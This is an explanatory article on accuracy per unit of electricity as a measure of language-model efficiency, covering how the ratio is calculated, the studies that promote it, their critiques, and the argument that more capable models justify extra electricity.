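# Accuracy per unit of electricity as a test of whether larger language models are worth their cost

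## How accuracy per unit of electricity is calculated

Accuracy per unit of electricity is the share of test questions that a large language model answers correctly, divided by the electricity its computers use to produce the answers. Researchers use it to compare the efficiency of models and of the chips that run them. Some also use it, more contentiously, to judge whether a larger model is worth what it costs to run.

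Interest in the measure has risen with data centres' electricity use. They used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Yang and Armour (2026) cite in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. The agency expects that figure to more than double by 2030, with AI as a major cause. Public rankings of models, however, usually list only test scores.

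### Where the electricity goes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next. Each prediction uses the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Modern models have billions of them. For every token, the chips fetch parameters from memory and calculate with them, and also fetch stored data about all the earlier tokens. A long answer therefore takes more electricity than a short one, and the last tokens of a very long answer take more than the early ones.

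Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but only about 5 billion active ones, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B uses all 70 billion for every token. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) sort models by active parameters because the active count affects the power and time that a question takes, while the total mainly determines how much memory the model needs. A model with more total parameters can therefore use less electricity per question.

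The ratios that researchers publish usually count the electricity used for inference (running the finished model to produce answers) but not for training (setting the model's parameters). The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Many current models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Those tokens use electricity too, even if the user never sees them. Testers set an output limit on the number of tokens a model may write for one question. Yang and Armour set theirs between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the test, and mark an answer as wrong if the limit cuts it off before the final result. Batching, or serving many requests on the same chips at once, spreads the power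 over more tokens and so lowers the electricity recorded for each answer.

"Scaling" a model can mean adding parameters, using more computation in training, or using more computation for each answer. Developers have usually done the first two together, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts the growth in training computation for the leading models at a factor of four to five a year. Developers were encouraged by a pattern, described by Bengio and colleagues, in which each tenfold increase in training computation has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount. Bengio and colleagues call this an empirical regularity that could break down at larger scales, and note that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the first stage of training and from extra computation at the time of use.

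These forms of scaling affect the electricity used per answer in different ways. More active parameters increase the electricity used per token. More thinking adds tokens, and later tokens use more electricity than earlier ones. Training the same design for longer on more data doesn't change the electricity used per token. If the model then answers more questions correctly at the same length, its accuracy per unit of electricity improves, provided the calculation excludes the electricity used for training.

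### What counts as accuracy

Researchers measure accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A program marks mathematics and multiple-choice questions by comparing the model's final answer with a key, and coding problems by running the code. One of Yang and Armour's benchmarks consists of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each model attempts every problem four times because scores on so few questions vary from run to run.

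Ordinary conversation has no answer key, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked a language model to compare each reply with one from a much larger model, and counted a win or a tie as correct. "Accuracy" here means something closer to "as good as the reference", so accuracy per unit of electricity depends on the choice of reference and judge. Even where the marking is exact, USCC cautions that a high benchmark score does not always carry over to real use.

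### From watts to the ratio

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy use is the total over a period. A device that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 joules (Oregon State University, *Energy Units*, 2001). A kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, is 1,000 watt-hours.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. The chip running it draws an average of 350 watts for six minutes, a tenth of an hour, so the test uses 35 watt-hours (Wh). The model gets 70 questions right. Dividing 70 by 35 gives 2 correct answers per Wh. Dividing 35 by 70 gives the inverse, 0.5 Wh per correct answer, or 1,800 joules.

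Published versions of the ratio differ mainly in their units. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which compares small models on mathematics problems, uses correct answers per watt-hour, as above. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) divides the percentage of correct answers by the average number of joules per question. In the invented test, that is 70% divided by 1,260 joules, or about 56 percentage points per kilojoule. All of these measures rank models in the same order on the same test, because each is a fixed multiple of the others or of their inverses.

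The electricity total has to include the questions the model got wrong. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text on small devices, calculates energy per correct answer by dividing the electricity used for all 25 gradable prompts by the number answered correctly. If the 30 wrong answers in the invented test were long and used 21 of the 35 Wh, counting only the electricity for the 70 right answers would give 14 Wh, or 0.2 Wh each, and leave out more than half of the electricity. Calculating a ratio of accuracy to electricity for each question and then averaging the ratios causes the same problem, because a wrong answer scores zero however much electricity it used. Saad-Falcon and colleagues avoid this by averaging accuracy and energy separately and then dividing.

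Real values vary widely around the invented 0.5 Wh. Yang and Armour measured the chips' electricity use while 86 openly available models took seven benchmarks. The median was 0.12 Wh per correct answer on a test of following instructions and 5.9 Wh on a coding test. On the AIME problems, energy per correct answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh. The highest values came from models that got almost nothing right, because energy per correct answer grows without limit as the number of correct answers approaches zero. Excluding models below 5% accuracy lowered the maximum to 50 Wh.

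### Why watts and joules give different answers

Dividing accuracy by watts leaves out how long a model runs. If two models both get 70 questions right on chips drawing 350 watts, but Model B takes twice as long as Model A, they have the same accuracy per watt even though Model B uses twice as much electricity.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Average power | 350 W | 350 W |
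| Time for the test | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Electricity used | 35 Wh | 70 Wh |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Correct answers per watt-hour | 2 | 1 |

The models have the same accuracy per watt, but A has twice the accuracy per watt-hour (or per joule), and its owner pays half as much for electricity. Accuracy per watt is still useful when power itself is limited, as it is on a laptop. Energy is the relevant quantity for costs and emissions.

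Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule can give very different results. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated that models and chips suited to local use improved 5.3-fold in accuracy per watt between 2023 and 2025, and 18-fold in accuracy per joule. Newer chips finished each answer much sooner, and only accuracy per joule includes that gain. Accuracy per watt can also overstate a chip's efficiency. Yang and Armour tested Nvidia's GB10, a desktop chip that draws far less power than a workstation card but takes much longer to do the same work. Its accuracy per watt would reflect the lower power but not the extra time.

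### Average and marginal

A ratio for a whole test is an average, so it can obscure how much electricity a larger model uses for each additional correct answer. Suppose a larger model gets 80 questions right on the same invented test and uses 80 Wh. It averages 1 Wh per correct answer, twice Model A's average. But its marginal gain over Model A is 10 correct answers for 45 extra Wh, or 4.5 Wh each, which is nine times Model A's average.

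Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues provide a real example, using another team's accuracy scores for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the 2024 AIME problems at five lengths of reasoning. They estimated the electricity use with a formula fitted to measurements of 13 other models. The formula's predictions are off by about 12% on average. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Tokens written per question | Accuracy | Joules per question | Average (points per kilojoule) | Marginal (extra points per extra kilojoule) |
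|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 | 33.7 | |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 | 46.8 | 52 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 | 33.1 | 25 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 | 25.8 | 17 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 | 20.3 | 10 |

Accuracy rises at every step, but average accuracy per kilojoule peaks at the second row and then falls. The average rises only when a step adds more points per kilojoule than the average before it. The step to 4,063 tokens added 52 points per kilojoule against a previous average of 34, so the average rose. Every later step added less than the average before it. Choosing the setting with the best average would mean using a model that gets 86% of the problems wrong. Someone using the marginal column would instead decide whether eight more points of accuracy justify almost 800 more joules per question.

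The electricity needed for each point of accuracy gained in that last step varies greatly between models. When Yang and Armour doubled the output limit for the last time on the 2026 AIME problems, each additional point took 1 Wh for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

### The question in dispute

The ratio is accuracy divided by the electricity used. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about whether the ratio can show whether making models larger is worth the extra computing and environmental impact. Those who favour the ratio want a single figure that covers both ability and electricity, such as the metric that Saad-Falcon and colleagues call intelligence per watt and use to judge small models. Supporters of larger models accept a worse ratio where a larger model can do things that a smaller one cannot. Yang and Armour keep accuracy and electricity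 separate, arguing that a ratio can favour models that use little electricity but perform poorly.

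## The case for judging language models by accuracy per unit of electricity

The researchers who first weighed the accuracy of language models against their cost considered the cost of training, not the electricity used per answer. Developers at the time competed on public leaderboards, where beating the previous best by a fraction of a point counted as an advance, however much the model had cost to build.

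### What small gains cost

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the energy used to train language models. They trained several models for up to a day each while sampling the processors' power draw, then scaled the results up to the full training times that the developers had reported. They added 58% for cooling and other data-centre overheads and converted the total to carbon dioxide at the average rate for US electricity. By their estimate, training BERT, a Google model from 2018, took about 1,500 kilowatt-hours and emitted roughly as much carbon dioxide as one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

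Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in the logs of one of their own projects, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences. They estimated that the electricity for all of these jobs cost $9,870, compared with $5 for training a single model, so most of the cost came before the final training run.

The most extreme example Strubell and colleagues gave was an English-to-German translation system that Google researchers had designed using an automated search. It scored 29.7 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches ones written by people. That beat the previous best by 0.1 points, and Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search cost at least $150,000 in rented computing time. They asked researchers to publish training times and computing needs so that others could do a "cost-benefit (accuracy) analysis" before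 choosing a model.

Their estimate of the search's emissions, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, was far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) cut it 88-fold, using details of the actual search, hardware and data centre. *Primer* (2021) gives the corrected figure as 3.2 tonnes, for 1,360 days of computing on one of Google's own AI chips. The $150,000 figure is more reliable, since it matches the rental price of 32,623 hours, also about 1,360 days, on the same type of chip.

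### Efficiency reported beside accuracy

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, used the name "Red AI" for research that in effect buys better accuracy with massive computing power. They wrote the cost of a result, R, as

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of experiments that the researchers run to choose the model's settings. Because the three multiply, modest increases in each add up to a large one. XLNet, a model from 2019, learned from about 32 billion pieces of words where BERT had used 3 billion, so D alone made it about ten times as expensive. As for H, one Google team trained more than 12,800 networks in a single search for a better design.

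Schwartz and colleagues also examined 60 papers from three leading AI conferences. Depending on the conference, 75% to 90% of these papers offered better accuracy as their main contribution. The gains could be small for the computation involved. For example, one well-known image-recognition model used almost 35% more computation than another and was half a percentage point more accurate.

In "Green AI", Schwartz and colleagues proposed that researchers report a "price tag" beside accuracy and that conferences give credit for efficiency. They chose floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a model performs, as the unit. They rejected electricity because the same model uses different amounts on different hardware, so readers could not compare models fairly. Strubell and colleagues had also asked for a hardware-independent measure.

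The founding papers therefore give a reason for using the ratio but don't propose it. Schwartz and colleagues wanted accuracy and efficiency reported side by side as two numbers, and they called efficient research a "valuable option not an exclusive mandate". A 2025 systematic review, also called *Green AI*, treats their wording as the basis for later definitions of the field.

### Who pays

The formula E × D × H covers making a model but not using it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a widely used model may cost far more to run than to train. They wrote that in that case it may make sense to choose a model that uses less energy per answer, even if its training was expensive. Today's ratios, which count only inference, rest on similar reasoning.

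Bender and colleagues repeated the $150,000 example, but their main argument was about fairness. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan should suffer the environmental damage from ever larger English models. Nobody was building models on that scale for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. On this view, a developer's willingness to pay for an extra point of accuracy doesn't show that the point is worth it, because part of the harm falls on other people, who may get none of the benefit.

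This is the strongest reason to consider electricity at all when evaluating a model, and it doesn't depend on the disputed emissions figure. It gives less support to any particular ratio, because accuracy per joule weights all joules and all correct answers equally, regardless of who lives with the consequences of the electricity use or who can use the answers.

The argument has since spread beyond research papers. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws on work by Varoquaux and colleagues, who argue that scale alone does not explain better performance and that some valuable uses do not require it. The framework recommends comparing every large model with simpler baselines and publishing figures such as samples processed per kilowatt-hour, though it accepts that scaling is sometimes justified.

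### One number for ability and electricity

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, gave the ratio its current form in November 2025 and have revised their paper since. They start from the history of computers between 1946 and 2009, when computing per watt doubled about every year and a half and work moved from shared mainframes to personal computers. For this to happen, personal computers had to meet their owners' needs on the power available at a desk, but they didn't have to outperform mainframes.

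The team expects language models to follow the same path. They cite ChatGPT data in which 77% of requests are for practical guidance, information or writing, and argue that such requests don't need the most capable models. "Frontier labs are right to build large models," Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote when they announced the study, but they object to companies using the same infrastructure to answer "write me an email". They want intelligence per watt to become "one of the north star metrics" for designing models and chips.

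The study defines four versions of the measure:

| | Per watt | Per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mean accuracy ÷ mean power | mean accuracy ÷ mean energy per question |
| Perplexity | 1 ÷ (mean perplexity × mean power) | 1 ÷ (mean perplexity × mean energy per question) |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Lower is better, so perplexity goes in the denominator of the efficiency ratio. Measuring it requires no answer key, but accuracy is closer to what users care about, and the study's main results use accuracy.

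Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip with about a million questions. Half a million came from real ChatGPT conversations, half a million were reasoning problems, and 38,500 were multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks. They defined a local model as one with at most 20 billion active parameters, small enough in principle for a laptop or workstation. They read power from the chips' own sensors every 50 milliseconds, and they ran one question at a time, which suits a laptop but makes data-centre chips look less efficient than they are in normal use.

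For each year they paired the best local model with the best local chip. The average power in the last column is the success rate divided by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt (points) | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.180 | 271 W |
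| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold because the success rate rose about 3.1-fold while power fell by a factor of about 1.7.

The team also tried to separate the contributions of models and chips. Better models improved accuracy per watt 3.1-fold on a fixed chip, and newer chips improved it 1.7-fold with a fixed model. For accuracy per joule, which rose 18-fold, the factors were 3.1 for models and 5.9 for chips. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, better models account for about two-thirds of the improvement per watt but only two-fifths of the improvement per joule, so whether model design or hardware contributed more depends on the measure. The two gains may also cover different periods, since the paper in one place gives 16 months for the 18-fold gain.

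### Doubts about the baseline and the judge

The first row of the table may exaggerate the trend. Mistral AI released a base model, Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, and a version tuned to follow instructions, which has "Instruct" in its name. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the 2023 model without "Instruct" but include the word for the 2024 model. A base model continues text and often fails to answer the question, so if the name in their table is exact, part of the gain from 2023 comes from comparing an untuned model with tuned ones.

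Consistent with that suspicion, the 2023 model succeeded on only about 43% of the easiest chat questions, those that a 2025 model with four billion parameters can handle. The test itself would also lower its score, though, because the study compared its replies with those of a much stronger 2025 model. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 avoids the problem because developers had tuned both models for conversation, and accuracy per watt still rose 2.3-fold in that year.

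For chat questions, a language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, on correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, any bias toward its own style would have understated the small models' performance.

A larger concern is that counting ties as successes hides how much better the strongest models are. A reply that is much better than the reference scores no higher than one that matches it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of the time, led the best local model by 0.3 points on the chat questions but by 16 points on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test with an answer key. A small model that writes adequate emails will therefore have an excellent ratio of accuracy to electricity on chat questions, which is reasonable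 for people who only want adequate emails.

The study's most quoted figure is that local models together "accurately" answered 88.7% of the questions, but this counts a question if at least one local model got it right. The best single model managed about 71%. The combined total rises as models are added, even if none of them improves. If twenty models guessed independently at random on questions with ten options, at least one would be right on 88% of them.

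### Larger models, watts and joules

Accuracy per watt is a poor guide to whether a larger model is worth running, because larger models score higher on it almost automatically. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Apple's M4 Max and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 57.5% | 69.5% |
| Points per watt, M4 Max | 0.163 | 0.197 |
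| Points per watt, B200 | 0.227 | 0.275 |
| Points per kilojoule, M4 Max | 3.80 | 3.51 |
| Points per kilojoule, B200 | 8.71 | 5.91 |

These figures imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts and the B200 about 250 watts with either model. When power doesn't change with model size, the more accurate model always has higher accuracy per watt. But the smaller model has higher accuracy per kilojoule on both chips. On the B200, it used about 6,600 joules per question, against 11,800 for the larger model. The larger model gained 12 points of accuracy for the extra energy, or about 2.3 points per kilojoule, roughly a quarter of the smaller model's average.

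The ranking of chips can reverse in the same way. In a small trial of 80 command-line tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had 3.7 times as much accuracy per watt on an M4 Max as on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. But its accuracy per joule was three times as high on the server, because the server finished each task about eleven times as fast.

The implied 350 watts is also about twice the 171 watts that the M4 Max apparently drew when running gpt-oss-120b. That is a mixture-of-experts model, which may well leave more of the chip idle. But at 350 watts, the headline 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt since 2023 would be about 2.6-fold.

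The ratio works better for engineering choices within one model. Storing parameters with fewer digits saves memory and electricity but makes a model slightly less accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cutting Qwen3-14B from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0% and its energy use by a factor of 3.2, so its accuracy per joule nearly tripled. The 4-bit version still scored slightly higher than the much smaller Qwen3-4B at full precision. A leaderboard of accuracy alone would rank the 16-bit version higher without showing that it used 3.2 times as much energy.

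### Sending easy questions to small models

The most practical argument for the ratio is that people could use small models for easy questions and large ones for the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million questions. A router, a program that chooses which model answers, could send each question to one of four small models on Apple M4 Max machines or to Qwen3-235B on Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. They compared the electricity this used with that of sending every question to Qwen3-235B.

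A perfect router sent 80.7% of the questions to small models and saved 80.4% of the energy. A router that was right 80% of the time saved 64.3%, with no loss of quality, and one that was right 60% of the time saved 48.4%. Each saving is almost exactly the perfect router's saving multiplied by the router's accuracy (80% of 80.4 is 64.3), because the simulation sends every misrouted question to the large model. A mistake therefore uses extra electricity but never produces a wrong answer.

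A real router would also make the opposite mistake and give hard questions to small models. If it erred equally often on easy and hard questions, about 4 in every 100 questions would go to a small model that couldn't answer them. Those answers would be wrong unless the system checked the small models' answers and reran the failures on the large one. Losing four points of accuracy may be acceptable for a saving of that size, but in the simulation the saving comes with no loss of accuracy.

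The saving is also hard to reconcile with the study's own measurements. Moving 80.7% of the questions saves 80.4% of the energy only if the small models use well under 1% of what the large model would use on the same questions. Yet Qwen3-8B used about 15 kilojoules, or 4 watt-hours, per question on the M4 Max. The large model would then need about a kilowatt-hour per question, hundreds of times the typical values that Yang and Armour measured per correct answer. The simulation probably overstates the saving, though the large model might have used far more energy on the easy questions than on the others.

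Any saving comes from using smaller models rather than from running them on people's own computers. For the same model, the B200 had 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max, even when answering one question at a time. A company could save more electricity by sending easy questions to small models in its own data centre.

The share of easy questions depends on the subject. Local models handled more than 90% of questions in creative fields but only 60% to 68% in architecture and engineering. On reasoning problems in the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, their success rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.7% between 2023 and 2025, and even the strongest open models mostly failed.

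The simulated router also never calculates accuracy per joule. It looks for the smallest model that can answer each question correctly, so accuracy is a requirement and electricity is the quantity to reduce. A router that chose the model with the highest average accuracy per joule would tend to send every question to a small model, including the 19% that needed the large one.

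## The case that greater ability is worth the extra electricity

Supporters of larger models argue that much of a model's worth lies in answering questions that a router can't send to a smaller one, and that accuracy per joule gives those questions no extra weight. They also argue that a single answer uses very little electricity and that any given level of ability costs less every year.

### Problems that only the most capable models solve

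A benchmark usually gives one point for each correct answer, however much the answer matters. In 2026, AI agents, which are models with tools such as web search and code execution, solved several open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of them. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. The other is the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns grids whose links are open or closed at random. A computer can check both proofs line by line.

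Suppose the Navier–Stokes problem were one question on a test of 100, and a large model solved it and scored 71, while a small model failed to solve it and scored 70. If the large model used twice as much electricity, its accuracy per joule would be about half the small model's. But on the Navier–Stokes question, which matters most, the small model's energy per correct answer would be infinite, because it used electricity without solving the problem. A published proof would also benefit everyone, which partly answers Bender and colleagues' complaint that the people who bear the environmental damage of large models may get none of the benefit.

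Chandra and colleagues also tested five agents on more ordinary work, using 50 unpublished calculations collected from physicists. Each had a numerical answer that a model could neither guess nor look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. Each agent attempted every problem once, with web access.

| Model | Solved (of 50) | Cost at list prices | Cost per solved problem | Tokens written (millions) |
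|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | 23.0 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | $312 | $14.84 | 9.7 |

DeepSeek has the lowest cost per solved problem, so a ratio of accuracy to cost would put it first. But Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved, and it solved 22 that DeepSeek failed. Those 22 cost an extra $79, or about $3.60 each, which is far less than the cost of a day of an expert's time.

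Astra, the more capable model, may not have used more electricity than DeepSeek. DeepSeek generated 25 times as many tokens and also processed far more input tokens. Astra used less electricity in total unless it used more than four times as much per token. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to check this. It doesn't publish Astra's size either, so the more capable models in the table may not be the larger ones.

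The infinite ratio also depends on the small model never succeeding. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, each success takes on average the electricity of 100 attempts, so the ratio is large but finite. Chance clearly affected these results. GLM solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, largely because an early sign error in the run with web access spread through a set of linked problems.

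Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A program can check a mathematical proof, but a new physics calculation has no established answer to compare against. In several cases where Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra wrong, the experts later found errors in their own solutions. The more capable model's advantage is therefore greatest where checking is difficult or where a weaker model would almost never succeed.

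The physics problems are also less important than the proofs. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to new cases, and note that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their results are good evidence that a capable model can save an expert's time, but weaker evidence that it can make discoveries.

### Price as a ceiling on electricity

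The physics test recorded dollars and tokens but not electricity. The price gives a rough upper limit on electricity use, because a company that charged less than its power bill would lose money on every answer. Astra cost $2.33 per problem attempted, which would buy about 23 kWh at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The true figure is almost certainly far lower, since the price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. Prices vary for reasons unrelated to electricity, too. GLM's two runs would have cost $683 at list prices, but the team paid $180 through a subscription.

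### The electricity used for one answer

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated electricity use from the workings of a data centre. They all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, and they have since published the study in the journal *Joule*. They calculated the electricity for a query, meaning one prompt and its answer, as

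Energy per query (Wh) = overhead × power × tokens ÷ (speed × 3.6)

The electricity a server uses for an answer, in kilojoules, is its power draw in kilowatts times the number of tokens in the answer, divided by the number of tokens it writes per second for all its users together. Multiplying this by the data centre's overhead, which is its total electricity divided by the amount that reaches the computers, and dividing by 3.6 gives the total for the answer in watt-hours. For example, if a server draws 7.1 kW and writes 2,300 tokens a second in a data centre with an overhead of 1.2, an answer of 300 tokens uses 0.31 Wh.

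Outsiders don't know these values for any particular query, so Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. They took speeds from Nvidia's published tests of open models on fully loaded servers and assumed a median answer of 300 tokens. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

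Companies' own figures are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, and Google has reported 0.24 Wh for a typical request to its Gemini app. According to Oviedo and colleagues, some widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they ignored batching and other standard methods of serving many users.

The same method gives a median of 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B. The extra 0.30 Wh would run a 20-watt laptop for about a minute. If the larger model's answer lets someone finish work and switch off the laptop a minute sooner, it saves about as much electricity as it added. The extra electricity has no benefit if both models answer equally well.

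The electricity a company has to supply depends on the average use per query, though, not the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a billion queries a day would take 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice the median. A minority of long answers raises the average, and the total also includes an extra 31% for networking, spare servers and uneven demand.

Long reasoning raises the energy used per query much further. With a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the median query took 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as before. If one query in ten were of this kind, the average across all queries would rise from 0.73 to 1.7 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues assumed that servers keep up their speed on answers longer than 4,000 tokens. Real servers slow down, so the estimate for long answers is probably too low.

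Astra wrote roughly 18,000 tokens for each physics problem, which would take about 14 Wh at 3.91 Wh per 5,000 tokens. This excludes the electricity used by its tools and by processing the roughly 730,000 tokens it took in per problem, most of them stored from earlier steps. Even ten times as much would be only 0.14 kWh for work that takes an expert up to a day. This is probably the best argument for accepting the extra electricity use, though it applies an estimate for open models to a closed one.

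### Expected savings

Oviedo and colleagues expect the electricity per query to fall by a factor of 8 to 20 as developers adopt improvements that are already in use or close to it. Better chips and data centres alone would lower the median from 0.31 to 0.16 Wh, better management of requests alone would lower it to 0.11 Wh, and better model designs alone would lower it to 0.08 Wh. To combine the three, they multiply cautious gains of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 to get about 8, and optimistic gains of 2, 2.5 and 4 to get 20.

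These are projections from published tests of individual techniques, and the savings from new model designs count only if the models still perform as well. Mytton adds in *Energy use of AI inference* that the savings are not automatic, partly because cheaper tokens may lead people to use more of them.

Some of the expected savings also come from avoiding large models, either by routing queries to smaller ones or by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. The projection is therefore stronger evidence that AI's electricity use can stay manageable than that the largest model should be used for everything, and Oviedo and colleagues recommend matching the model to the task. Supporters of scaling can reply that distillation needs a large model, so part of the electricity used for that model also contributes to the abilities of the small ones distilled from it. Small models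 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for example, performed about as well as models three to five times their size.

### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and Denain work at the research group Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the study. The team combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and then fitted the equation

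C = k log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the computation used to train it, k is how much ability extra computation buys and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168.

Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C fixed despite that rise, the natural logarithm of F has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means F falls by a factor of about six. On this estimate, a model that needed a given amount of training computation last year needs about a sixth of it today.

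The uncertainty is very large. The three Llama generations gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. But a commenter on the copy on the forum LessWrong objected that most of that result came from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had used unusually large amounts of computation, which made later models look very efficient by comparison.

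Even a reliable figure would describe training computation, not electricity per answer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that gains from better chips and better methods multiply, so the saving in training electricity should be larger than the saving in training computation. For answers, the closest evidence is the 3.1-fold gain in accuracy per joule that Saad-Falcon and colleagues credited to better models. If that took two years, it averaged about 1.8-fold a year, far slower than sixfold.

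### Evidence from inside the companies

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the company's data about training. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in methods.

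Kaplan compared models by their loss after the first stage of training, a measure closely related to perplexity. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. These gains came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

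This supports the claim that ability can grow without a larger first stage of training, but the electricity per answer may still rise. o3 is a reasoning model, so part of its advantage comes from the extra tokens it writes for each question, and generating those tokens uses electricity.

The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't check this, and Kaplan concedes that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". A count of operations also doesn't show how much electricity the training used.

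This year's best model can be expensive even when the price of last year's ability falls. Training computation for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, which offsets most of a sixfold saving. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times more, and inferred that it was about five times larger.

Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that new models cost the same as older ones or less until Anthropic released Fable. Many buyers apparently decided that Fable's extra ability wasn't worth the extra money for their work. In billing data from companies that use Ramp, a payment-card firm, Fable 5 received 8% of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, while the older Opus 4.8 received 28%.

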